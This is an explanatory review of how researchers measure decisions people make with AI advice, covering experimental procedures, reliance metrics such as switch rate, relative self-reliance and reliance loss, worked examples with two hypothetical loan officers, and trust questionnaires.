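# Measuring human decisions made with AI assistants: trust calibration, perceived control, ethical awareness and other outcomes beyond accuracy

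## Why the share of correct decisions is not enough

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read X-rays this way, judges consult risk scores before deciding on bail, and lenders and recruiters use similar systems to screen applicants. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes. To test whether this works, researchers mostly measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 16 of them reported accuracy.

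Accuracy is worth measuring, but people who behave very differently can get the same percentage of decisions right. That percentage also doesn't measure some things that matter about a decision, such as whether the person felt in charge or noticed that somebody's rights were at stake.

### The judge and the advisor

Most experiments in this field borrow their design from the psychology of advice. In this design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, an advisor gives advice to a judge, who is responsible for the final decision (*Does More Advice Help?*, 2024). In AI studies, the participant is the judge and the model is the advisor.

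In a trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a prediction with two possible answers and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a short written explanation, and have to pick out the features it highlighted to show that they read it. Then they predict and rate their confidence again. The researchers compare the two predictions to see what the advice changed.

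*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that most studies offer one piece of advice that the person can take or leave, while the chat assistants people now use can elaborate, answer objections and restate their position. Such exchanges sometimes help people follow advice more selectively than a fixed explanation does, and sometimes lead them to follow wrong advice. Findings from experiments with a single piece of advice may therefore not apply to a long conversation.

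### Advice at once, or after a first answer

The trial just described follows the sequential, or two-step, procedure, in which the person records an answer, sees the advice and may then revise the answer. In the concurrent, or one-step, procedure, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once.

The sequential procedure gives the researcher two answers to compare, one from before the person sees the AI's advice and one from after. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that without the first answer, agreement is ambiguous, because the person may have taken the advice or may have reached the same answer independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that if the first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the second.

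In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prefer the concurrent procedure, which shows the AI's recommendation from the start, because many real workflows include no independent human decision before the AI is used. They add that people who answer first may anchor on their answer, or stay too close to it. The choice of procedure seems to depend on what researchers want to measure. In their 2021 review of studies on trust, *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux counted 46 that presented a recommendation without asking for a decision first and 14 that asked for one. All seven papers with a working prototype showed the recommendation immediately. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis collected, which had to measure whether reliance was appropriate, 20 recorded a first answer and only 4 used the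 concurrent procedure (some used both).

Tejeda and colleagues found a partial way around the trade-off. Their participants classified noisy images, with AI advice beside the image in some blocks and no help in others. A statistical model used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these what the person would probably have answered alone. The researchers compared this estimate with the assisted answers to infer how often people switched to the AI's answer. In a second experiment, which recorded people's first answers, the observed switching closely matched the model's predictions. The method needs many unaided trials on the same material, which a working hospital or bank may not have.

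When people see the AI's advice can also affect how often they agree with it, even if accuracy barely changes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to mark which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately (the one-step group), and eight gave provisional answers before seeing it (the two-step group). Accuracy was 91% in the one-step group and 90% in the two-step group. But when the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group marked it too in 71% of cases, against 65% in the two-step group. On the findings where experts seldom dispute the truth, the one-step group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these last gaps are hardly larger than the statistical noise.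 It is clearer that the two-step group rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's.

In the same data, only about 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been correct about 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists, but would have missed every finding that was present.

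Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, also found similar overall accuracy but different errors in two conditions. Their participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. In the last experiment, with 86 people, one condition showed the AI's prediction immediately, and the other asked for an answer first and showed the prediction only if it contradicted that answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants did better in the answer-first condition when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, the reverse of the pattern among the radiologists. The loss seems to come from cases where a participant's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so they saw no contradiction that would prompt them to reconsider.

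The order in which people see AI output matters in other settings too. In the legal judgment experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who gave their verdict before seeing a mistaken AI assessment came closer to what the testimonies indicated than people who saw the assessment first. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced readers most when they came before the reviews. Reliance measured with one order therefore does not reliably predict behaviour with the other.

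### Trust, reliance, reliability, control and ethical awareness

Suppose a bank uses a system that recommends whether to grant each loan, and a loan officer decides. The officer, the applicant and the bank all have a stake in the decision.

Trust is the officer's attitude that the system will help them reach their goal when the result is uncertain and they could be harmed. Vereschak and colleagues favour a definition of this kind, from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, because it treats trust as an attitude and includes vulnerability and positive expectations, the three elements they consider essential. If nothing is at stake, they would call it confidence. Only 22 of the 83 papers in their review defined trust at all. The officer's trust affects how much checking feels necessary to them. The bank cares about trust because staff who distrust a system may stop using it.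 The applicant cannot control how much the officer trusts the system but is affected by it, and may or may not trust the process themselves. Researchers seldom study the applicant's trust. In about 94% of the experiments that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, the participant played the direct user.

Reliance is a behaviour, in this case the officer following the software's recommendation. It is easiest to see when the recommendation differs from the officer's own first answer. Some researchers, including Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Trust is the Same*, call it "behavioral trust". That term can confuse readers, because trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour can easily occur without each other. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who follows a doctor's suggestion because there is no other option, and of another who trusts the suggestion but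 cannot afford it. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Reliance matters to the applicant because the loan depends on what the officer does, whatever the officer thinks of the software. By measuring reliance, the bank can learn whether the officer is actually checking the recommendations. The officer may also have to answer for following a recommendation that turns out badly.

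Reliability is how often a system's advice is correct on a stated kind of task. A system that is right about 80% of all loans might be right about 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of the self-employed. An officer who knows only the overall figure will underestimate the system's reliability for salaried applicants and overestimate it for the self-employed, who face twice the overall error rate. The bank needs the separate figures to decide where to use the system.

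Perceived control is the officer's sense that they, not the system, determine the decision and its result. Actual control is their power to change the decision. An officer may have an override button but feel that pressing it is pointless, or may feel in charge while approving whatever appears on the screen. Perceived control helps make the job worth doing for the officer, and it may affect whether they accept responsibility. An applicant who appeals to a human needs that person to have actual control. The bank needs to know about both, because it may hold the officer answerable for decisions they could not change.

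Ethical awareness is noticing that a decision affects people's interests or rights, or involves a moral rule, before judging what is right. An officer shows it when they pause to consider that this month's refusals all come from one neighbourhood, whatever they then conclude. If the officer never notices, nobody considers the applicant's complaint before the decision is final. The lapse can become a legal problem for the bank, and the officer may later regret a decision they never recognised as a moral one.

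### Two people who both score 77

Imagine 100 cases with a yes-or-no answer. The person alone is right in 65 of them and the AI in 80. The cases divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Person wrong alone | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In these invented counts, the person is right 65% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. In practice, people and AI systems may well get the same cases wrong.

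With only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree in the 59 cases where both are right or both are wrong. They disagree in the other 41, where exactly one of them is right. If nobody changes an answer that the AI has just confirmed, users' final decisions can differ only in those 41 cases. This is a mild assumption, since none of the ten students in a pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) changed a confirmed answer.

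User A ends with the AI's answer in 20 of the 28 cases where only the AI is right, and User B does so in 16. User A keeps their own answer in 5 of the 13 cases where only the user is right, and User B does so in 9.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right from the start | 52 | 52 |
| Takes the AI's correct answer | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Keeps their own correct answer | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
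| Correct final decisions | 77 | 77 |
| Follows the AI when they disagree | 28 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Gives up a correct answer for wrong advice | 8 | 4 |
| Keeps a wrong answer against correct advice | 8 | 12 |

A and B both make more correct decisions than the 65 they would have made alone, but fewer than the 80 the AI makes without them. A user who always picked the right side of a disagreement with the AI would make 93. The two users look the same on these measures, but A follows the AI in most disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, while B follows it in fewer than half and rejects wrong advice far more often. If these are loan applications, eight of A's applicants received a wrong decision that A would have gotten right without the AI, compared with four of B's.

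The tie also depends on the AI being right in 28 of the 41 disagreements. Suppose the economy changes and the AI is right in only 20 of them, while both users follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. A would then decide about 22 of the 41 correctly and B about 26, compared with 25 each before. Someone who had seen only their two scores of 77 would have had no reason to expect this difference.

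A third user never opens a file, accepts 95 of the 100 recommendations and overrides 5 at random. On average, 76 of the accepted recommendations and 1 of the overrides are correct, which again makes 77. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong and the AI is better than chance, expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice they accept. A new feature, such as an explanation beside each recommendation, can therefore raise accuracy just by leading people to accept more advice. Two features can also look equally effective by this measure when one leads to more overrides and the other to fewer.

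A concurrent study would show that A's final answer matched the AI's in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and that B's matched in 11. It could not show that each user would have made 7 of those errors anyway.

Improving decisions requires more detail than the share correct, because A and B need different help. A should probably slow down and question the advice more, while B misses 12 useful corrections. Sometimes it is better to change how the person and the AI work together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compared the usual advisor role with a scheme in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The scheme gave more accurate decisions in all ten datasets, but accuracy alone could not explain why. The paper attributes the advantage to people's weak ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

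### What else there is to measure

Better counts of who followed which advice would still not measure perceived control or ethical awareness. The numbers in the table could be the same whether B felt free to override the system or dreaded a reprimand each time, and whether or not A considered that a family might lose its home after a refusal.

The share of correct decisions also does not show how well people will decide later. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, warns that good results during a test can depend on brittle habits, such as copying the AI's output without understanding when it fails. People who do this score well until the system meets unfamiliar cases or is unavailable. *Beyond AI advice* lists the gradual loss of decision-making skill among the drawbacks of using AI as an advisor. To detect this loss, researchers have to test people without the assistant.

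Besides accuracy, then, these outcomes need measures of their own:

- Appropriate reliance: does the person follow the advice when that is the better choice, and not otherwise?
- Reported trust: what attitude does the person express towards the system, and does it predict what they do?
- Trust calibration: does the person's belief about how often the system is right match how often it is right?
- Perceived and actual control: does the person feel that the decision is theirs, and could they really change it?
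- Ethical awareness: does the person notice whose interests or rights the decision touches?
- Skill, effort and self-knowledge: how well does the person decide without the assistant, how hard do they still think, and do they know how good they are?

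## How to measure whether people follow the AI in the right cases

Users A and B both made 77 correct decisions out of 100, but A followed the AI in 28 of their 41 disagreements with it and B in only 20. Several measures distinguish A from B, but these measures differ in what they count as a mistake, so a user who looks too trusting on one can look fine on another.

### Eight ways a decision can go

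When researchers record a first answer, the AI's advice and a final answer, each is either right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Three schools label these combinations differently. The labels below come from the comparison by Raees and Papangelis, and the last two columns give the number of cases of each kind for A and B. A dash means the school leaves that combination out.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
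|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 7 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 | 12 |
| wrong | right | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 20 | 16 |
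| right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 8 | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 5 | 9 |
| right | right | wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 52 | 52 |

Under the traditional view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. These labels depend only on the advice and the final answer, so they can also be used in concurrent studies. But the rows labelled "appropriate" are the ones that end in a right answer, so the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy, which is 77% for both users. Somebody who ignored the advice would score 65%.

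The separate error rates for right and wrong advice are more useful. B accepts less of the wrong advice than A, but rejects 12 of the 80 right recommendations, while A rejects 8. The error rates for wrong advice still include the seven mistakes that each user would have made without the AI.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore keep only the four rows where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. When the two agree from the start, the case doesn't show whether the person relies on the AI. The researchers also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when someone abandons an answer the AI has just confirmed. They see an ethical difference between AI advice leading someone to abandon a right answer and a person failing at a case they could not have solved anyway.

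A measure restricted to disagreements between the person and the AI cannot detect the effect of advice that confirms a mistake. Such advice may stop the person from looking again, which seems to have happened in the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, keep all eight rows and look at how the system influences the result. They call this influence technological dominance. Its harmful part is automation bias and its useful part is algorithm appreciation. They use "over-reliance" to mean that the person gave way to the system, whether the result was good or bad. "Beneficial over-reliance" therefore means that the advice corrected a wrong answer, which the other two schools would call a success. Over-reliance figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the term in the same sense.

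### Counting agreement and changes of mind

The simplest measures ignore whether anybody was right.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It is 87% for A and 79% for B. A bank could calculate the rate from its ordinary records, without knowing which loans turned out well. But 59 of those agreements would have occurred without the AI.

The switch rate removes this overlap:

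Switch rate = disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

For A this is 28/41, or 68%, and for B it is 20/41, or 49%.

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a loan officer first puts the chance of default at 10%, the system puts it at 30%, and the officer settles on 15%. The officer has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. With yes-or-no answers, each disagreement gives either 0 or 1, so the average equals the switch rate. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, an officer who moves away from the advice, from 10% to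 5%, also gets 0.25.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) consider agreement and switching insufficient for judging an AI's effect on decisions. In the running example, a user with B's switch rate of 49% could finish with anywhere from 59 to 85 correct decisions, depending on which 20 recommendations they took.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turned their four rows into two fractions, one for each way of being right in a disagreement:

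Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 20/28 = 71% | 16/28 = 57% |
| Relative self-reliance | 5/13 = 38% | 9/13 = 69% |

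It helps to read the two figures together. A user who always follows the AI in a disagreement scores 100% and 0%, and one who never does scores 0% and 100%. For a user who follows it at random, at whatever rate, the figures add up to about 100%. A's add up to 110% and B's to 126%. In these disagreements, A follows right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 62% of the time, while B's rates are 57% and 31%. B is clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. A does as well as B overall only because A follows the AI more often and the AI is usually right.

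The dominance view summarises the same four counts as odds ratios, using formulas given in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). The ratio for automation bias is the odds that a case is a right answer lost to wrong advice, divided by the odds that it is a right answer kept despite wrong advice. Values above 1 indicate harmful dominance. Over 100 cases, A's ratio is (8/92) ÷ (5/95), or 1.65, and B's is (4/96) ÷ (9/91), or 0.42. The ratio for what Cabitza and colleagues call detrimental algorithmic aversion compares right advice rejected with right advice taken in the same way, and values below 1 indicate useful dominance. A's ratio is 0.35 and B's is 0.72. The AI therefore influences A strongly both when its advice is right and when it is wrong.

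Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI classified half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 39% with highlighting and 30% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlighting and 72% without, which was not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered self-reliance.

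The data are weaker than this suggests, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points and self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose. The 72% self-reliance without highlighting is high mostly because participants tended to keep their own answers. They followed right advice in 30% of the relevant disagreements and wrong advice in 28%, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With highlighting, the rates were 39% and 31%, a small improvement that may be real.

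Newer results on explanations are no more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be taken as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, with 274 participants, explanations did not improve any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included similar examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

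### What 22 experiments measured

Raees and Papangelis reviewed which of these measures researchers use. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, found 729 records and kept 22 experiments. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the field as a whole is probably less careful than their sample. Ten of the 22 take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

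After accuracy, the most common measure was over-reliance, which 13 experiments reported. Only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, 8 agreement and 8 switching. Five reported accuracy on the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. This measure doesn't distinguish A from B, because both score 25/41. One experiment used the weight of advice.

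The same name can refer to different measures. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that a person abandoned for wrong advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. For A's 100 cases, that gives 8/41, or 20%. Dividing by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong gives 8/13, or 62%. The traditional view, which also counts mistakes that the AI merely confirmed, gives 15/20, or 75%.

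The review also sorts the things researchers tried, or varied, by their effect on appropriate reliance:

- Helped: cognitive forcing (interface steps that make people think before accepting advice), explanations in the form of logical deductions, a second opinion, and greater cognitive effort.
- Hurt: difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the system, self-assessment, and domain knowledge.
- No effect: explanations by example, explanations that highlight important features, and showing the AI's uncertainty.

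Two of the successes on this list may partly reflect a general reluctance to follow the AI. According to the review's tables, the experiments on cognitive forcing and cognitive effort counted over-reliance but not under-reliance, and anything that makes people follow less advice, good or bad, will reduce over-reliance. The experiments on second opinions and logical explanations counted both errors. The evidence is also limited because twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience, and seven simulated the AI.

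### Judging the choice by what the person could know

All measures that use a correct answer score a decision by how it turned out. If a loan officer follows the system on a type of loan where it is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong this time, that is over-reliance under the traditional view, even though following the advice was the sensible choice.

Under the definition by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), people should rely on a system in situations where it is more accurate than humans, and should not rely on it when it is inaccurate, ideally whenever it is wrong. People can learn which kinds of case a system handles better than they do, but nobody can meet the ideal of spotting every individual error.

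*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) abandons grading by outcome. It shows that the usual definition can produce contradictory recommendations, as it does for A. A does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests A should follow the AI more. But A accepts wrong advice 15 times and rejects right advice only 8 times, which suggests A should follow it less.

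Their alternative compares the real user with an imaginary rational one. The rational user sees the case, the user's own first answer and the AI's advice, and knows how often each tends to be right in cases that look like this one. To apply this to A and B, we need something visible that separates the cases. Say that it is self-employment, and that the 41 disagreements divide as follows:

| | AI right | Person right | Total |
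|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant self-employed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Applicant not self-employed | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 28 | 13 | 41 |

The method then needs five quantities.

**Reliance level.** This is the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

It is the switch rate in different notation, so A's is 68% and B's is 49%.

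The **rational baseline, R₀**, is the best score someone can get by always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is the larger of 80 and 65, so R₀ = 80.

**Rational benchmark, R.** The rational user follows the AI when the applicant is not self-employed, which gives 20 correct answers, and otherwise keeps the person's answer, which gives 12 more. Adding the 52 cases in which the person and the AI were both right from the start gives R = 84. The rational user follows the AI in 21 of the 41 disagreements, or 51%, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance level. A user who follows the AI more often than this over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

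The **value of rational complementation**, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that combining the person and the AI can add to the score of whichever does better alone. Here it is 4 correct decisions. Combining them could not produce a perfect score of 93, because self-employment only roughly indicates which of them is right.

The **mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ,** is the best score a rational user could get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user does, but could choose in which cases to follow it.

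The user's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts. If S is the user's actual score,

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − S) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

A has to follow the AI 28 times. The best choice is to follow it for all 21 applicants who are not self-employed, which gives 20 correct answers, and for 7 of the self-employed. The AI is right for 40% of the self-employed, so those 7 give 2.8 correct answers on average. Keeping the person's answer for the other 13 gives another 7.8. The total is 20 + 2.8 + 7.8 + 52 = 82.6. A's reliance loss is (84 − 82.6)/4 = 0.35, and the discrimination loss is (82.6 − 77)/4 = 1.40.

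B has to follow the AI 20 times, one fewer than the ideal. The best choice is to follow it for 20 of the 21 applicants who are not self-employed. B then gets about 19.05 correct answers from following the AI, 0.05 from the remaining one of the 21 and 12 from the self-employed. Adding the other 52 gives a total of 83.1.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (appropriate: 51%) | 68% | 49% |
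| Best score at that level | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Reliance loss | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| Total | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The totals match because the users have the same score and benchmark. The totals exceed 1 because both users did worse than the baseline.

A loses 1.4 correct decisions by over-relying on the AI and 5.6 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Just following the AI less often would not recover the 1.4. Unless A gets better at choosing, following less of both the correct and incorrect advice would lower the score, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. A needs to learn that the AI is poor at judging the self-employed.

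In the table, B has a slightly larger discrimination loss than A, even though B told right advice from wrong much better. The loss measures how many fewer correct decisions a person made than the best choices at the same reliance level would have produced, not the person's ability to choose. If each user had followed the AI at random, at their own rate, A would have scored about 75.2 and B about 72.3. B's choices therefore add 4.7 correct decisions and A's add 1.8. A researcher interested in skill should also report a comparison with chance.

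The losses also depend heavily on what the researcher assumes a person could have noticed. Real cases contain free text, images and dozens of details, so nearly every one is unique. If the researcher treats each case as unique and takes the data at face value, the rational user in effect knows every right answer in advance. The benchmark becomes 93, and the appropriate number of times to follow the AI becomes 28. This reverses the diagnosis of the two users, although their decisions are the same as before. A follows the AI 28 times, so A's reliance loss falls to zero, while B now under-relies and loses 8 decisions as a result.

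Because of this problem, Guo and colleagues treat the face-value calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check on held-out data that the groups are not too fine. Any study that reports these losses should give both bounds.

### Three older experiments seen this way

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three well-known experiments. They used the upper bound and then confirmed their conclusions with the grouped version.

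The first is a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different amounts of help from an AI. Lai and Tan found that as the help increased, people did better and accepted more of the advice. In the reanalysis, the AI alone beat the assisted people in almost every condition, and even a rational user would have gained very little from consulting the human answers. Such an experiment can show how closely people approach the AI's accuracy, but it is poorly suited to finding human-AI teams that beat the AI.

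In that study, reliance loss was similar in the condition that showed a heatmap of the important words and the one that stated the AI's overall accuracy. Discrimination loss was smaller with the stated accuracy, which is puzzling because that figure is the same for every review. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure gave people some information about how the predictions relate to the truth, which a heatmap does not.

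In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of a superior AI by choosing one about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People using the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

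In the reanalysis, people over-relied on the AI in every condition, including the one without explanations, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their scores and the benchmark came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A designer worried about over-reliance might add a warning that the system makes mistakes, but this would have addressed only the smaller loss. Reducing the larger loss requires helping people recognise the questions that the AI tends to get wrong.

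In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021), participants read a defendant's profile and predicted whether that person would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, and others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the appropriate rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. They also found that participants came closer to what was possible in the task when they gave a probability of re-arrest than when they answered yes or no.

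Schoeffer and colleagues reached a similar result with different data and a different method. They reanalysed the image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that asking people for a first answer brought the rate of agreement closer to its ideal but lowered the quality of their choices. Two reanalyses are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, the two-step procedure that most of these measures require changes the behaviour they are meant to measure.

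### How much people follow, and how well

The method of Schoeffer and colleagues does without a first answer. It separates the quantity of reliance, meaning the agreement rate, from its quality, meaning how well people choose what to accept. For yes-or-no decisions, three totals are enough: the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy. For A these are 80%, 87% and 77%, and

right advice accepted = (80 + 87 + 77 − 100) ÷ 2 = 72%

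By subtraction, A accepts wrong advice in 15% of all cases, rejects right advice in 8% and rejects wrong advice in 5%. Readers can therefore work out how participants used the advice even from an old paper that reports only three percentages.

The same totals limit how many cases a user could have got right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a user who agrees with it in 87% of cases, as A does, must get between 67% and 93% right. For a user who agrees in 79% of cases, as B does, the range is 59% to 99%. Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance, Q, as the user's position in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A and B both got 77% right, so Q is (77 − 67)/26 = 0.38 for A and (77 − 59)/40 = 0.45 for B. Schoeffer and colleagues say that a user over-relies when they agree with the AI more often than it is right, which applies to A but not to B.

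They recommend Q for comparing studies because, they say, it does not depend on the AI's accuracy. That seems to be a mistake, since the AI's accuracy appears in the formula. In one experiment they reanalysed, the AI was right about 67% of the time and participants who saw fixed explanations had a Q of 0.29. In another, the AI was right 57% of the time and participants without explanations had a Q of 0.53. People who accepted advice at random, as often as these participants did, would have scored about 0.33 and 0.43. The participants in the second experiment did choose better than those in the first, but by roughly half as much as the raw figures imply. As with discrimination loss, comparing the score with chance is more informative than the score alone.

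A team can also beat its AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, the person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 decisions and the person blindly accepts 95 recommendations, the chance is about 31%. Schemmer and colleagues say that people have achieved appropriate reliance once the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so a participant who never read the cases would sometimes meet their criterion.

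At the other end, if the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts less than 80% of its advice cannot be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose which advice to accept.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Needs the right answer | Needs a first answer | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | no | no | Includes cases where the person would have agreed anyway |
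| Switch rate, weight of advice | no | yes | Treats good and bad advice alike |
| Over- and under-reliance, traditional view | yes | no | Blames the AI for mistakes people would have made alone |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | yes | yes | Ignores confirmed mistakes; rests on few cases per person |
| Dominance odds ratios | yes | yes | Same four counts, in labels that are easy to misread |
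| Reliance and discrimination loss | yes | yes | Depend on what the researcher assumes people could notice |
| Quality of reliance, Q | yes | no | The score for guessing changes with the AI's accuracy |

The small number of cases makes individual scores very imprecise. In the hotel-review experiment, each participant received wrong advice on about 8 reviews and was initially right a little over half the time. That leaves roughly four cases for calculating one person's relative self-reliance, so a single change of mind moves it by about 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people can be reasonably precise, but one employee's score from an afternoon's test would be nearly useless.

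Relative AI reliance is also calculated from different cases for different people, because it includes only those the person first got wrong. Experts usually err on hard cases, while beginners also err on easy ones. If experts follow correct advice less often, the reason may be that correct advice is harder to recognise on hard cases. The same problem arises when a new feature, such as a training session, changes people's first answers.

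Most of these measures suit a choice between fixed answers. Guo and colleagues restrict their method to choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, which excludes estimates that fall between the two. Raees and Papangelis add that text from generative AI often has no single right answer and that people can accept part of it. Such text, like many real decisions, may therefore be impossible to classify as "right" or "wrong".

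When right answers exist, researchers could clear up much of the confusion over definitions by publishing the eight counts from the first table for every condition. For yes-or-no decisions, readers could then calculate every measure here except the two losses, which also require details of the individual cases.

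## What trust questionnaires measure, and why they predict behaviour poorly

Researchers cannot measure trust by counting who followed which advice, so they usually ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Some studies use a single statement written for the study, which makes results hard to compare, while others borrow a longer scale from research on automation.

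### The twelve-item scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale in 2000, for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the person is confident in it.

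Some researchers average the trust and distrust items separately. Others recode the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 items into one trust score. Recoding treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so a person who isn't suspicious counts as trusting.

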